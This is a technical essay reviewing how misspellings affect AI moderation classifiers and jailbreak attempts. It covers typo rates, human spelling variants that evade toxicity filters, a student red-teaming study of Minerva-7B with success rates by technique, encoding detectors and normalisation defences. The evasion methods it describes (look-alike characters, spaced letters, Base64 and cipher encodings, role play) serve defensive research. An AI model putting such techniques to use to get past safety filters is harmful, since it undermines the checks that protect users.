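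*WaLLM* (2025), a paper on a question-answering chatbot for WhatsApp, reports a much lower figure for spelling errors alone. The chatbot's developers read a random sample of messages and found spelling errors in 9% of those that users had typed freely. One user's message, "Why my gums start aching... occasionally", has a grammatical error but no misspellings, so it would count towards Wang's total but not the 9%. Only 96 people used the chatbot, and 6% of them sent 80% of the queries, so the result mostly reflects how about six people type.

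Message length may explain part of the gap between the two figures. If each word has a probability *e* of containing a misspelling, and errors occur independently, the probability that a message of *n* words contains at least one is

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If somebody misspells one word in 100, a 10-word message has about a 10% chance of containing a misspelling, a 50-word message about 40%, and a 160-word message about 80%. The same typist could therefore produce either of the published figures, depending on how long their messages are. An error rate per word would be easier to compare between studies than the share of messages with an error.

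In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic grammar checker on about 1,000 English conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-1M, two public collections of chats. Users wrote an average of 150 words over seven messages, or about 21 words per message. At one misspelling per 100 words, 19% of messages that long would contain at least one. Real users had an error rate of 9.17, compared with 1.98 to 2.95 for GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 when they played users with the same tasks. Because the checker counts grammatical errors as well as misspellings, this comparison is more useful than the rates themselves. The WildChat conversations are older than the analysis, dating from April 2023 to May 2024, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026).

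People do not always make more errors than machines. In the same study, GPT-5.2 had an error rate of 9.91 when it was simply told to act as a human user. In the group chats of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people made about twice as many spelling errors as AI agents overall, but one model, Qwen2.5-14B, came close to the human rate.

None of these studies gives a reliable rate of misspelling for ordinary prompts, but they show that errors are common enough that any large chatbot constantly receives misspelled messages from people who aren't trying to deceive it.

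### How people alter abusive words

People also change spellings on purpose, and did so in online comments long before they could try it on chatbots. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, collected over 600,000 variant spellings from about 18 million texts. They chose sources with a lot of offensive language, including social media posts, Wikipedia editors' discussions and news site comments.

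They found the variants by extending Soundex, an old method of indexing surnames by sound. Soundex keeps a name's first letter, drops the vowels and converts the remaining consonants to digits, so "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. The extended version can keep more of the opening letters and treats digits and symbols as the letters they resemble. Looking up a word then retrieves everything that sounds similar and differs by only a few characters, such as "republikan" for "republican".

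Le and colleagues found that people vary spellings in more ways than the usual attack programs, which tend to follow fixed rules such as swapping neighbouring letters or substituting accented ones. People repeat letters, insert hyphens, capitalise part of a word to bring out a second meaning, or use letters that sound the same. Some of these changes seem meant to express a feeling rather than avoid a filter.

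To measure the difference, the researchers took variants of offensive words from three attack programs and from their own collection, then checked how many appeared in real comments. For Reddit, they used five words and counted a variant only if at least 50 people had used it. For news sites, they used over 3,000 words and searched 34 million comments.

| Source of the variants | Found on Reddit | Found in news comments |
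|---|---|---|
| TextBugger (imitates typing errors, among other changes) | 51.6% | 7.1% |
| VIPER (accented characters) | 3.2% | 0.13% |
| DeepWordBug (look-alike characters) | 0% | 0.27% |
| Collected from human writing | 82.4% | 55.7% |

The last row has an advantage because its variants came from human writing. The low figures for the three programs are more informative. Robustness tests use many machine-made spellings that people seldom or never write, so a classifier's miss rate on them may differ from its miss rate on real comments.

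Realistic variants can still reduce detection. Le and colleagues tested Perspective, one of the filters in the *HateCheck* experiment, on 200 toxic comments. Its score, which they call precision, fell from 0.95 to 0.90 when they replaced a random quarter of each comment with human-written variants, and to 0.82 when they replaced half. Variants chosen to lower the score most, some of them machine-made, reduced it to 0.12.

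The collection does not separate accidental changes from deliberate ones. Most of the entries are variants of ordinary words, so the 600,000 spellings are not a count of attempts to get past a filter. Human judges could not easily have separated the two kinds of change either. When they were asked which of two altered comments a person was more likely to have written, they chose the one with variants written by people about 70% of the time, and one of their main reasons was that its errors looked like genuine typos.

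### Altered spelling in jailbreak attempts

Giarrusso and colleagues asked 48 students to attack Minerva-7B, a small chatbot model trained on Italian and English, so the students' intent is certain. In two-hour sessions, the students tried to make it break its rules, including by expressing bias, giving harmful information or revealing a secret word. The researchers labelled 1,364 conversations by technique, often giving a conversation more than one label.

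| Technique | Conversations | Share of all conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role play and fictional scenarios | 696 | 51.0% | 15.1% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| No technique | 110 | 8.1% | 6.4% |
| All conversations | 1,364 | 100% | 13.6% |

Encoding and obfuscation had the lowest success rate of any family of techniques. This family includes surface obfuscation, the category that covers misspellings, but also split words, paraphrases, other alphabets, codes, hidden instructions and short trigger phrases. The published totals don't list surface obfuscation separately. It appeared in at most 10.2% of the conversations.

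Its success rate was probably much lower than 9.4%. The family succeeded 13 times, and the trigger phrases succeeded 12 times when students used them without any other technique. If those 12 are among the 13, all the other kinds of obfuscation succeeded at most once in the remaining 98 conversations. Giarrusso and colleagues also report that the family, apart from the trigger phrases, had little effect on the model.

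This is weak evidence about how attackers use misspellings when a moderation classifier screens their prompts. The students were attacking the language model itself, so the results depend on whether it understood and refused the request, not on whether a separate filter detected it. The 7-billion-parameter model may also have failed to read some of the more heavily altered prompts. And students in a short classroom exercise may choose different techniques from people who repeatedly attack commercial chatbots. Still, the students were free to alter their spelling, and about nine-tenths of their conversations involved no obfuscation of any kind.

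### Whether a misspelling is a warning sign

Even if attackers misspell more often than other people, a misspelled prompt is not necessarily likely to be an attack. The answer also depends on how rare attacks are. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(attack | error) = P(error | attack) × P(attack) / P(error).

Assume that 80% of attacks and 40% of ordinary prompts contain an error, and that one prompt in 1,000 is an attack. All three numbers are assumptions. The 40% is borrowed from Wang's broad count, and the 80% is a guess that favours the warning sign. Out of a million prompts:

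- 1,000 are attacks, of which 800 contain an error
- 999,000 are ordinary, of which 399,600 contain an error

Therefore, 400,400 prompts contain an error, and 800 of them (0.2%) are attacks. An operator who blocked every prompt with an error would stop 800 attacks, let 200 through and turn away almost 400,000 harmless requests.

An error does double the odds of an attack, but the odds were tiny to begin with. The next table changes the assumptions.

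| Ordinary prompts with an error | Attacks with an error | Attacks among all prompts | Chance that a prompt with an error is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 40% | 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.25% |
| 9% | 80% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 40% | 80% | 1 in 100 | 2.0% |
| 9% | 80% | 1 in 100 | 8.2% |

Even in the last row, which uses *WaLLM*'s lower error rate and ten times as many attacks, more than nine out of ten flagged prompts would be harmless. For a flag to be right half the time when one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, only about 0.08% of ordinary prompts could contain an error, which is far below every published error rate.

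The assumed difference between attackers and other users may also come mostly from prompt length rather than spelling ability. If both groups made one misspelling per 100 words, almost exactly 40% of ordinary 50-word prompts and 80% of 160-word attacks would contain at least one, as in the example. Attacks may be longer because people often write more when they build a fictional scenario. An operator could measure length directly instead of counting misspellings. Attackers who have a language model write their prompts might even make fewer errors than ordinary users.

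A misspelling could still add a little to stronger evidence. If other signs already put the chance of an attack at 10%, a misspelling that doubles the odds raises it to about 18%, provided the signs are independent.

Software that looks only for misspellings of sensitive words has to work out what each misspelled word is. It can then judge the request by its meaning, and the misspelling adds much less. Repeated attempts might be more revealing, for example when somebody sends the same refused request several times with different spellings. But people also resend messages to correct typos, so an operator would need to measure how often that happens before relying on the pattern.

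### Counting characters per token

A filter can look for unusual text without checking each word's spelling. In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) propose dividing a prompt's character count by its token count. The ratio is high for ordinary English and low for encoded text, which the tokenizer splits into short fragments. This takes almost no extra computation, since the prompt has to be tokenized for the language model anyway.

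Zychlinski and Kainan, of the software company JFrog, took about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets and rewrote each in five ways. They reversed the text, shifted every letter three places in the alphabet (a Caesar cipher), replaced letters with digits and symbols, converted the prompt to binary, and converted it to Base64, a standard computer encoding. They then chose the best threshold for each of four tokenisers.

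| Tokeniser | Threshold, characters per token | Accuracy, reversed text | Accuracy, each other encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.1% | 99.4% |

For each tokeniser, the filter's accuracy was identical on four encodings. This is probably because it caught nearly all of the encoded prompts and its errors were ordinary prompts that fell below the threshold, which are the same in every comparison. Each comparison has equal numbers of ordinary and encoded prompts, so an accuracy of 99.6% would mean a false alarm rate of about 0.8%.

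At that rate, if one prompt in 1,000 were an encoded attack and the filter caught them all, about 11% of its flags would be correct. This is over 50 times the figure for misspellings in the first Bayes example, because ordinary prompts seldom have the feature this filter looks for.

#### The effect of ordinary typos

The results cover fully encoded prompts, and ordinary typos may affect the ratio differently. One of Zychlinski and Kainan's examples, a 613-character, 114-word passage from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech, allows a rough estimate. GPT-4o's tokeniser divides the passage into 128 tokens, or 4.79 characters per token. When the passage is encoded with a Caesar cipher, it has 294 tokens, or 2.09 characters per token.

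Suppose that each typo adds *k* tokens and leaves the number of characters about the same. With *m* typos, the ratio becomes

613 / (128 + *mk*).

It falls below GPT-4o's threshold of 2.92 once the typos have added 82 tokens. "Doctro" takes one more token than "doctor" in GPT-4o's tokeniser, and misspelling a longer word can add two or three.

| Version of the passage | Extra tokens per typo | Total tokens | Characters per token |
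|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 128 | 4.79 |
| Typo in one word in ten | 2 | 150 | 4.09 |
| Typo in every second word | 1 | 185 | 3.31 |
| Typo in every second word | 2 | 242 | 2.53 |
| Caesar cipher | not applicable | 294 | 2.09 |

Only the last two versions fall below the threshold. By this estimate, a careless typist who writes a paragraph is unlikely to trigger a false alarm. For the same reason, the filter would almost never catch a harmful request with a few ordinary typos.

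Fewer typos are needed to push a short message below the threshold. "Can the doctor see me on Monday?" has 32 characters and would typically take eight tokens, a ratio of 4.0 characters per token. Misspelling "doctor" as "doctro" lowers the ratio to 3.56. A second typo that split "Monday" into three tokens would lower it to 2.91, just below the threshold.

Zychlinski and Kainan also suggest applying the filter to a sliding window of, for example, five tokens, to find a coded phrase inside normal text. This would make false alarms from typos more likely, because one long misspelled word can fill most of a window. The four fragments of "develpoment" in the example from Kaplan and colleagues average 2.75 characters, within the range of the four thresholds. An operator would have to test the windowed version on ordinary misspelled messages before using it to block anything.

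### Who gets flagged by mistake

Misspellings cause more false alarms for some users than for others. If errors occur independently, someone who misspells one word in 100 will have a misspelling in 26% of their 30-word messages, while someone who misspells one word in 20 will have one in 79%. A rule that treats any misspelling as suspicious would therefore flag the second person about three times as often, whatever they ask about.

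People with dyslexia, a learning difficulty that commonly affects spelling, are probably closer to the second case. The same is probably true of many people writing in a second language. *How Important is ‘Perfect’ English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) builds its test prompts on this expectation, with some spelling errors based on imperfect knowledge of English and others on guessing from a word's sound. But it assumes that second-language writers and people who write casually make more of these errors, and does not measure how many they make in real prompts.

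People who misspell often are worse off than other users only if typos raise the classifier's false alarm rate. Granite Guardian 3 2B flagged up to 62% of safe prompts with a typo in every keyword, and with a classifier like that, these people could lose access to much of the service. An operator could check for this by asking second-language and dyslexic writers for harmless prompts and comparing their false alarm rate with that of other users. An average over all users can hide the problem, because a small group with a high false alarm rate barely changes it.

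Tokenisers often use more tokens for the same amount of text in Arabic or Chinese than in English, so unaltered prompts in those languages can have as few characters per token as encoded English. To avoid wrongly flagging these prompts, *Broken-Token* adds a second tokeniser, from GPT-2, which tends to split each Arabic or Chinese character into several tokens. If the decoded tokens add up to more characters than the original text, the filter treats the text as a different script rather than a code.

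The harm a mistake does also depends on what the person needed. Health and well-being was the largest category of questions to *WaLLM*, at 28%. Someone who is refused an answer to a hurried question about a symptom may lose more than someone who is refused a poem.

### What chat logs leave out

Chat logs contain what people typed but not why, so an accidental "doctro" looks the same as a deliberate one. A researcher can make a reasonable guess from the rest of the conversation, but many conversations are a single request.

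Labels in existing collections don't solve this problem. WildChat's tags mark some conversations as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* excludes all of these together, and describes them as mainly jailbreak attempts, sexual requests and inputs too ambiguous to categorise. Liu and colleagues also started from the part of WildChat without toxic content. These choices are sensible for studying ordinary use, but they remove the conversations needed to compare misspelling rates between attackers and other users. WildChat's users also agreed to let researchers record their chats in exchange for free access, which may have discouraged some attackers.

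If a classifier misses misspelled attacks more often than clean ones, a log of the attacks it caught will understate how often attackers misspell. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 attacks contain misspellings, and that the classifier catches 90% of the clean ones and 70% of the misspelled ones. It catches 450 clean and 350 misspelled attacks, so misspellings appear in 44% of the attacks in the log and in 75% of the 200 it missed. An operator who studied only the log would also see none of the cases in which misspelling had helped an attack get through.

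A second, stronger detector can find some, but not all, of the missed attacks. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 conversations in which a jailbreak had succeeded, and asked whether the user was attempting one. It recognised the attempt in 65.9% of the conversations, and in 78.0% when its instructions included the catalogue of techniques. A search of chat logs with the same method could therefore miss between a fifth and a third of successful attacks, if they resembled these.

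Human reviewers could instead read a random sample of all prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, they would have to read about 100,000 prompts to see 100 attacks, and they would miss any they didn't recognise.

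## Tests of cleaning up text before it is classified

Most people who misspell a prompt mean no harm, so an operator can't simply block misspelled text. It can try to correct the text before it reaches the moderation classifier, which Bassani and Sanchez suggest may help the guard models they tested. Rewriting text into a standard form is called normalisation. Some kinds only replace one character with another and take almost no time, while others guess which word the writer meant, which takes longer, and they may guess incorrectly.

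### One sentence in five steps

Suppose "Can the doctor see me on Monday?" arrives with the first word in full-width letters (wide versions of the alphabet made for East Asian text), a digit in place of a letter, a word with spaces between its letters, a repeated letter and an ordinary typo. The table shows what each cleanup step changes.

| Step | Text after the step |
|---|---|
| None (as typed) | Ｃａｎ the doctro s e e m3 on Mondaaay? |
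| Unicode standard form | Can the doctro s e e m3 on Mondaaay? |
| Replacing substituted characters | Can the doctro s e e me on Mondaaay? |
| Closing up spaced words | Can the doctro see me on Mondaaay? |
| Collapsing repeated letters | Can the doctro see me on Monday? |
| Spelling repair | Can the doctor see me on Monday? |

Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, often allows more than one way to write the same thing. For example, "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. Unicode defines four standard forms (NFC, NFD, NFKC and NFKD). Each represents letters like "é" in only one way, and NFKC and NFKD also replace full-width and decorative letters with plain ones. None of them replaces a Cyrillic letter with the Latin letter it resembles, because the two belong to different alphabets.

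The standard forms also leave "doctro" unchanged, because it consists of six plain letters. An operator can therefore normalise every message this way and still pass every ordinary typo to its classifier.

Character folding covers the next two steps, replacing substituted characters and closing up spaced words. Replacement uses a table of substitutes, such as "3" for "e", and needs exceptions because the table could also turn "at 10" into "at io". To close up a spaced word, software can join neighbouring single letters, but a simple rule would turn "Can I s e e the doctor?" into "Can Isee the doctor?" Collapsing repeated letters, a separate step after folding, is easier because hardly any English word has the same letter three times in a row. A rule that shortens only runs of three or more corrects "Mondaaay" and leaves "see" unchanged, though it might turn "seeee" into "se".

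Spelling repair takes a word that isn't in the dictionary and lists the dictionary words within a small edit distance. "Doctro" is one edit from "doctor" if a swap counts as a single change, and two if it doesn't. If there are several candidates, the simplest rule is to choose the most common one. In "Can thr doctor sre me om Monday?", each typo is one wrong letter, but this rule would produce "Can the doctor are me of Monday?", because "are" and "of" are more common than "see" and "on". A better tool also considers the surrounding words.

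Moffett and Dhingra (2025), in *Close or Cloze?*, measured how much context helps. They altered one word in each of 5,000 summaries of scientific papers and asked three language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters to recover it. Without the summary, the models recovered 50% to 53% of the words with typos. With the summary, they recovered 63% to 74%, but they also got wrong 7% to 16% of the words they had recovered without it.

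### Undoing disguises

In *Adversarial Text Normalization*, Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov (2022) describe a normaliser they designed at Meta and tested on hate speech classifiers. It replaces decorative and look-alike characters, removes characters inserted into a word, and fills in words that are partly starred out. To remove punctuation, it counts the marks inside each word, ignoring those at either end. If there are enough, and the word doesn't resemble a web address, it replaces the marks with spaces and joins the remaining single letters.

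The team tested five classifiers, each with 125 million parameters. Their developers had trained them on sentences that people wrote to fool earlier versions, but this did not protect them against simple disguises. Invisible characters cut accuracy on *HateCheck* to below 15%, and the normaliser raised it by up to 48.9 points. Among the disguises the normaliser covers, inserted punctuation had the smallest gain, at 6.1 points.

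The normaliser does not correct spelling. It leaves one of the team's examples, "This is augmentde texht", unchanged, and the classifiers' scores on text with typos stayed about the same. Bitton and colleagues left out spelling correction because they considered anything that requires knowledge of words too slow for their purpose.

The normaliser helped little when people chose the alterations themselves. Security specialists at the company wrote 98 altered hateful texts, at first from their own knowledge and later with the normaliser's code in front of them. The classifiers' average score on these texts was 39.5% without the normaliser and 41.3% with it. If the score is a share of texts, the average gain is fewer than two texts per classifier. The team attributes the small gain to the many texts that contained typos or digits in place of letters, which the normaliser does not reverse.

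#### A Polish classifier

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested a similar method on a small Polish safety classifier with 124 million parameters. The classifier decides separately whether a text contains hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime or self-harm. It detected 54% of all the hateful sentences in HateCheck-PL, the Polish version of the hate speech tests, but only 41% of those with added spaces. It also flagged 33% of the sentences that were not hateful.

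Partly because of these results, the team added a cleaning step before the classifier. It replaces Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes with Latin letters, changes digits that stand in for letters back into letters, removes spaces between the letters of a word, and collapses repeated letters. It doesn't change web addresses, email addresses or numbers.

The team then disguised 520 harmful Polish prompts in six ways and compared the classifier's results with and without cleaning. They report macro F1, which combines two quantities for each category. Precision, *P*, is the share of flagged texts that belong in the category, and recall, *R*, is the share of texts in the category that the classifier flags. Then

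F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

and macro F1 is the plain average over the five categories. On the undisguised prompts it was 0.496. The last two columns of the table show how many of the classifier's decisions differed from those on the undisguised prompts.

| Disguise | Macro F1, not cleaned | Macro F1, cleaned | Decisions changed, not cleaned | Decisions changed, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | 0.477 | 0.496 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
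| Digits for letters | 0.415 | 0.471 | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Inserted spaces | 0.409 | 0.485 | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 0.296 | 0.476 | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Missing accents and similar marks | 0.486 | 0.486 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Heavy combination | 0.343 | 0.426 | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Average | 0.405 | 0.473 | 8.7% | 3.0% |

On average, the disguises lowered macro F1 by 9 points, and cleaning recovered 6.9 of them. The disguises changed about 226 of the classifier's 2,600 decisions (five categories for each of 520 prompts), and cleaning reduced that number to 78.

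Three of the six disguises resemble things people do by accident: holding a key down too long, hitting the space bar in the middle of a word, and leaving out the marks that distinguish Polish letters such as "ą" from "a". Repeated letters did the most damage, and cleaning removed most of it. The missing marks did little damage, and the software deliberately doesn't restore them. Restoring them would often mean guessing, since "sad" is Polish for "orchard" and "sąd" is Polish for "court".

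None of the six involves a missing letter, a neighbouring key pressed by mistake or two swapped letters. The results therefore show that cleaning can undo disguises and some careless typing, but they do not cover typos like "doctro".

Górski and colleagues warn that their test is "a partly closed loop". They wrote both the disguises and the software that reverses them, so the results may not apply to someone who adapts to the cleaning step. They had also trained the classifier on some texts altered with three of the tested disguises (look-alikes, digits and missing marks) and with typos, for which they reported no separate test. In an early comparison on undisguised prompts, this training raised macro F1 from 0.601 to 0.611 for the model they chose, raised it for a second model and lowered it for a third.

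The prompts limit the results in two other ways. Only four of the 520 count as vulgar, so a fifth of the macro F1 score depends on how the classifier labels four texts. The collection also has no safe prompts, so the test cannot measure whether cleaning causes false alarms. The team had already found that a good score on this collection can hide false alarms. When they tuned the classifier's thresholds on it, the classifier scored well there but flagged every safe text in another collection as crime.

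### A small model that recovers words

Fixed tables can reverse only the substitutions listed in them. Moffett and Dhingra instead trained a small language model, ByT5, to recover the original words. ByT5 reads text as bytes, one for each ordinary English letter, so a typo can't split a word into unfamiliar tokens.

One test compared ByT5 with five people, the standard spellchecker Aspell, and GPT-4. All of them received single words without context, which explains why the people did not do better.

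| | Typos | Look-alike characters |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.9% | 63.2% |
| Aspell | 47.2% | 37.9% |
| GPT-4, without examples | 66.2% | 74.5% |
| ByT5, trained on the same kind of change | 45.4% | 78.9% |
| ByT5, trained on other kinds of change | 31.2% | 22.3% |

ByT5 recovered more look-alike words than GPT-4, but only after training on the same kind of disguise. It did slightly worse than the spellchecker on typos, even with suitable training. A small repair model may therefore work well only against disguises it was trained on.

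The researchers used the version trained on look-alikes to protect a moderation classifier, Mistral 7B, which judged whether social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a harmful comment above a harmless one, fell from 0.80 on the original comments to 0.65 when look-alike characters altered half of the words. Repairing the comments with ByT5 first raised the AUC to 0.77, recovering 80% of the loss.

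ByT5 only received words with characters outside the basic English set, so it would never have received "doctro". Yet in the same experiment, typos in half of the words lowered Mistral's AUC to 0.67, almost as far as the look-alikes did, and typos in only one word in eight lowered it to 0.74. Accidental typos would have less effect, because the researchers altered the words that had the most influence on a hate speech classifier. An operator could send every word to a repair model, but ByT5 recovered fewer than half of the isolated typos and would have many more chances to damage correct words.

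### Repairing ordinary typos

Zhu and colleagues ran the most detailed test of spelling repair, though they measured reasoning rather than moderation. When one word in ten had a neighbouring-key error, the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B on school arithmetic fell from 84.5% to 70.6%. Swapped letters lowered it to 56.9%. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, its accuracy fell from 87.8% to 80.3% with neighbouring-key errors and to 81.2% with swapped letters.

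To find the misspelled words, they built a detector that uses three signals and never sees the correct text:

- **Rarity.** The word is missing from the vocabulary or people seldom use it.
- **Surprisal.** A small language model gives the token a low probability. Surprisal is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the token given the text before it, so unlikely tokens have high values.
- **Fragmentation.** The tokeniser splits the word into unusually many pieces for its length. This is the inverse of the ratio that Zychlinski and Kainan propose, measured word by word.

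The detector that flagged words by a majority vote of the signals had an F1 score of 0.77 to 0.81, depending on the language model. Fragmentation alone scored 0.70 to 0.75, so most of the information was already in the tokeniser's output.

Repair was less successful. The software replaced each flagged word with the most common word within two edits, which correctly restored 67.0% of the misspelled words. A more cautious version, which accepted only words one edit away and otherwise left the text alone, restored 69.9%. The researchers also give a false repair rate of 22% to 25%, apparently the share of flagged words that were spelled correctly. If both rates apply to the same words, 100 flagged words would include about 51 typos that the software corrects, 25 that it doesn't, and 24 correctly spelled words.

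They tried the repair on four models and two tests, with 100 questions for each combination. It did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the eight combinations and significantly reduced it in one. On correctly spelled questions, it caused no significant loss, although samples of 100 would not reveal a small one.

An ordinary spellchecker did no better. On 100 questions, it gained three correct answers about passages with neighbouring-key errors and lost one about passages with swapped letters. In arithmetic, it gained two and lost four. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

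#### What this means for a filter

Arithmetic is a hard test of spelling repair because a dictionary can't recover a changed digit. When letters were swapped in problems the models had solved in clean text, the models got 77% wrong if the typo was in a number and 33% wrong if it was not. Moderation classifiers rarely depend on exact numbers, so they may benefit more from repair than these results suggest.

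A simple calculation gives an idea of the possible benefit. Suppose that a message has two important words, each with a typo, and that software restores each one with a probability of 0.67, independently of the other. At least one word is intact after repair with probability

1 − (1 − 0.67)² = 0.89,

while both are intact with probability 0.67² = 0.45. A filter that needs only one of the words would have what it needs in 89% of such messages. One that needs both would have them in fewer than half. The gain in detection therefore depends on the classifier as well as the repair tool, and it has to be measured on moderation prompts.

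### Cleaning first or learning to restore

*ReCAST* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports such a measurement for disguised spelling. The researchers work for the phone company China Unicom. Fraudulent senders disguise Chinese text messages by replacing characters with others that sound or look similar, splitting characters into their parts, or inserting symbols. The test set contains 1,000 real messages, about a quarter each of fraud, gambling, pornography and harmless text.

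The researchers compared four ways of using the same 9-billion-parameter model. In the first, the model classifies the message as it arrives. The second is the same, but the model is trained on an extra 20,000 disguised examples. In the third, one copy of the model restores the text and another classifies it. In the fourth, the model learns to restore text during training but outputs only a label in use.

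| Method | Accuracy | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify directly | 75.8% | 20.8% | 6.8% | 0.67 s |
| Classify directly, with more training examples | 80.6% | 14.9% | 6.4% | 0.68 s |
| Restore, then classify | 83.4% | 13.8% | 2.8% | 1.42 s |
| Learn to restore, then classify directly | 86.6% | 10.5% | 2.8% | 0.71 s |

Restoring the text first reduced both kinds of error, which changing the threshold could not have done. The harmless messages had no deliberate disguises, but some had typos and unusual characters, so the lower false alarm rate may partly reflect better handling of ordinary errors. The difference rests on few cases, since the direct classifier raised 17 false alarms among 250 harmless messages and classification after restoration raised 7, each in a single training run.

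The separate restoration step also more than doubled the delay. Huang and colleagues avoided the extra delay with the fourth method. A much larger language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, helped to prepare examples that mark each disguised passage, name the type of disguise and give the restored text. The smaller model first learned to produce all of this along with the label. In a second stage, the team trained it to give only the label for nine-tenths of the examples and to do the full task for the rest, so that it would still be able to restore text. When the team asked the finished model to mark the disguises in 200 harmful messages, it found exactly the right passages in 89% of them.

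The comparison may slightly understate how well the separate restoration step can work, because its classifier was trained on original messages rather than restored ones. But a classifier that receives only restored text also receives every mistake in the restoration, and it can't use information from the original that the restoration lost.

Simple character folding is much faster. The normaliser by Bitton and colleagues processed about 77 texts a second on an ordinary server processor, or 13 milliseconds each, so one server would need about 3.6 hours for a million messages. An operator could therefore fold characters in every message and use slower repair only where a fast detector finds a likely typo.

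### When cleaning changes the meaning

A repair tool can only choose words in its vocabulary. If somebody writes "Can Dr Hause see me on Monday?", a tool without that name in its vocabulary may change it to "House". This makes no difference to a filter for medical appointments, but other mistakes can affect a filter's decision. A tool without the slang word "sus" could change "That email looks sus" to "That email looks us" and remove the only sign that the writer suspects a scam. A tool could also add false evidence by changing "Docker", the name of a software product, to "doctor", which is two edits away. "Can you restart Docker on Monday?" would then become a request about a doctor and could trigger the medical appointment filter.

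None of these studies measured how often repair damages names or slang in real prompts. The false repair rate that Zhu and colleagues report suggests that it could happen often, although they tested exam questions rather than chat messages. An operator can add names and slang to the dictionary, but both change constantly. An operator can also correct only clear cases. Huang and colleagues, for example, instructed their model to restore a passage only when confident and otherwise leave it unchanged.

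Folding can do similar damage in other languages. The Russian word "сор", which means litter, consists of three Cyrillic letters that look like the Latin letters in "cop", so software that folds every Cyrillic look-alike would turn it into "cop". Folding only words that mix the two alphabets would avoid this, but it would miss a disguised word written entirely in look-alikes. Removing all accents turns the Polish word "sąd" (court) into "sad" (orchard). Using a spelling dictionary for the wrong language is worse, because it treats almost every word as a mistake.

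Some messages are about spelling, and a question such as "Is it recieve or receive?" makes no sense once it is corrected. The language model should therefore get the original text, and only the classifier should get the cleaned copy. When Zhu and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B correct the typos in a prompt before answering it, the model's accuracy on questions about passages with neighbouring-key errors fell from 73% to 13%, because it rewrote parts of the passage that the questions depended on.

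Giving the classifier a cleaned copy and the language model the original keeps repair errors out of the prompt that the model answers. But if the repair tool turns a harmful word into a harmless one, the classifier may classify the copy as safe while the language model receives the harmful original.

### Classifying one version or both

An operator can guard against such mistakes by classifying both versions and flagging the message if either looks unsafe. This catches everything that either version would catch alone, but it also combines their false alarms. For safe messages,

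P(either flagged) = P(original flagged) + P(cleaned flagged) − P(both flagged).

The false alarm rate is at least that of the worse version and at most the sum of both versions' rates. None of the studies above tested this method, so the following counts are invented. They are for one classifier on 200 unsafe and 1,000 safe prompts, all misspelled.

| Rule | Unsafe prompts missed (of 200) | Miss rate | Safe prompts flagged (of 1,000) | False alarm rate |
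|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 60 | 30% | 10 | 1.0% |
| Cleaned only | 30 | 15% | 12 | 1.2% |
| Flag if either is unsafe | 24 | 12% | 15 | 1.5% |
| Flag only if both are unsafe | 66 | 33% | 7 | 0.7% |

Classifying both versions catches six more unsafe prompts than classifying the cleaned text alone, and flags three more safe ones. That ratio is favorable only because the test has so many unsafe prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 were unsafe, a million misspelled prompts would include 1,000 unsafe ones. Classifying both versions would catch 30 more of those and flag about 3,000 more safe prompts, or 100 for each additional catch.

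For a fair comparison, the operator would have to raise the thresholds until the combined rule flags no more than 12 safe prompts in 1,000. Some, perhaps all, of the six additional catches would then disappear. Whether any remain depends on how often the two versions produce different scores for the same unsafe prompt.

Whether to classify only the cleaned text or both versions also depends on the kind of error a classifier makes on misspelled text. With Granite Guardian 3 2B, the problem was false alarms. If repair were perfect, classifying only the cleaned text would reduce its false alarm rate for mixed typos from 50% to 3%, while flagging a prompt if either version is classified as unsafe would leave the rate at 50% or more. Typos made Llama Guard 3 8B miss unsafe prompts but rarely made it flag safe ones, so classifying the original text as well would probably add few false alarms.

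Running the classifier on both the original and the cleaned version of every message would double the computation. Most of the extra computation is avoidable, because messages that cleaning leaves unchanged don't need a second run. The remaining second runs and the extra false alarms would be limited to messages that the software had altered, so they would mostly affect people who misspell often, write in slang or mention names that the dictionary lacks.

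## Tests of classifiers trained to read misspelled text directly

An operator can use a classifier that tolerates misspellings instead of correcting messages first. Developers have tried adding misspelled examples to the training data, building classifiers that read letters instead of tokens, and training classifiers to assign the same label to texts with the same meaning. These methods leave the message unchanged, so they avoid the risk that a correction tool will turn a harmful word into a harmless one.

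### Training on misspelled copies

The simplest method is to misspell some of the training examples with a program and keep their original labels. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) alters about 10% of the characters in 30% of its phishing filter's training examples. At that rate, "Can the doctor see me on Monday?" would have about three wrong characters, more than most people type by accident.

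Random errors like these are a form of data augmentation. Adversarial training instead looks for the changes that do the classifier the most harm. The phishing filter's designers also use a simple version of this, the fast gradient method, which alters the vectors that represent the tokens. If *g* is the direction in which the classifier's error grows fastest, the method adds

ε*g* / ‖*g*‖

to the vectors, where ε is a small number, and trains the classifier to label the result correctly. Such a small shift does not imitate a typo that splits a word into different tokens, which is a reason to train on misspelled text as well.

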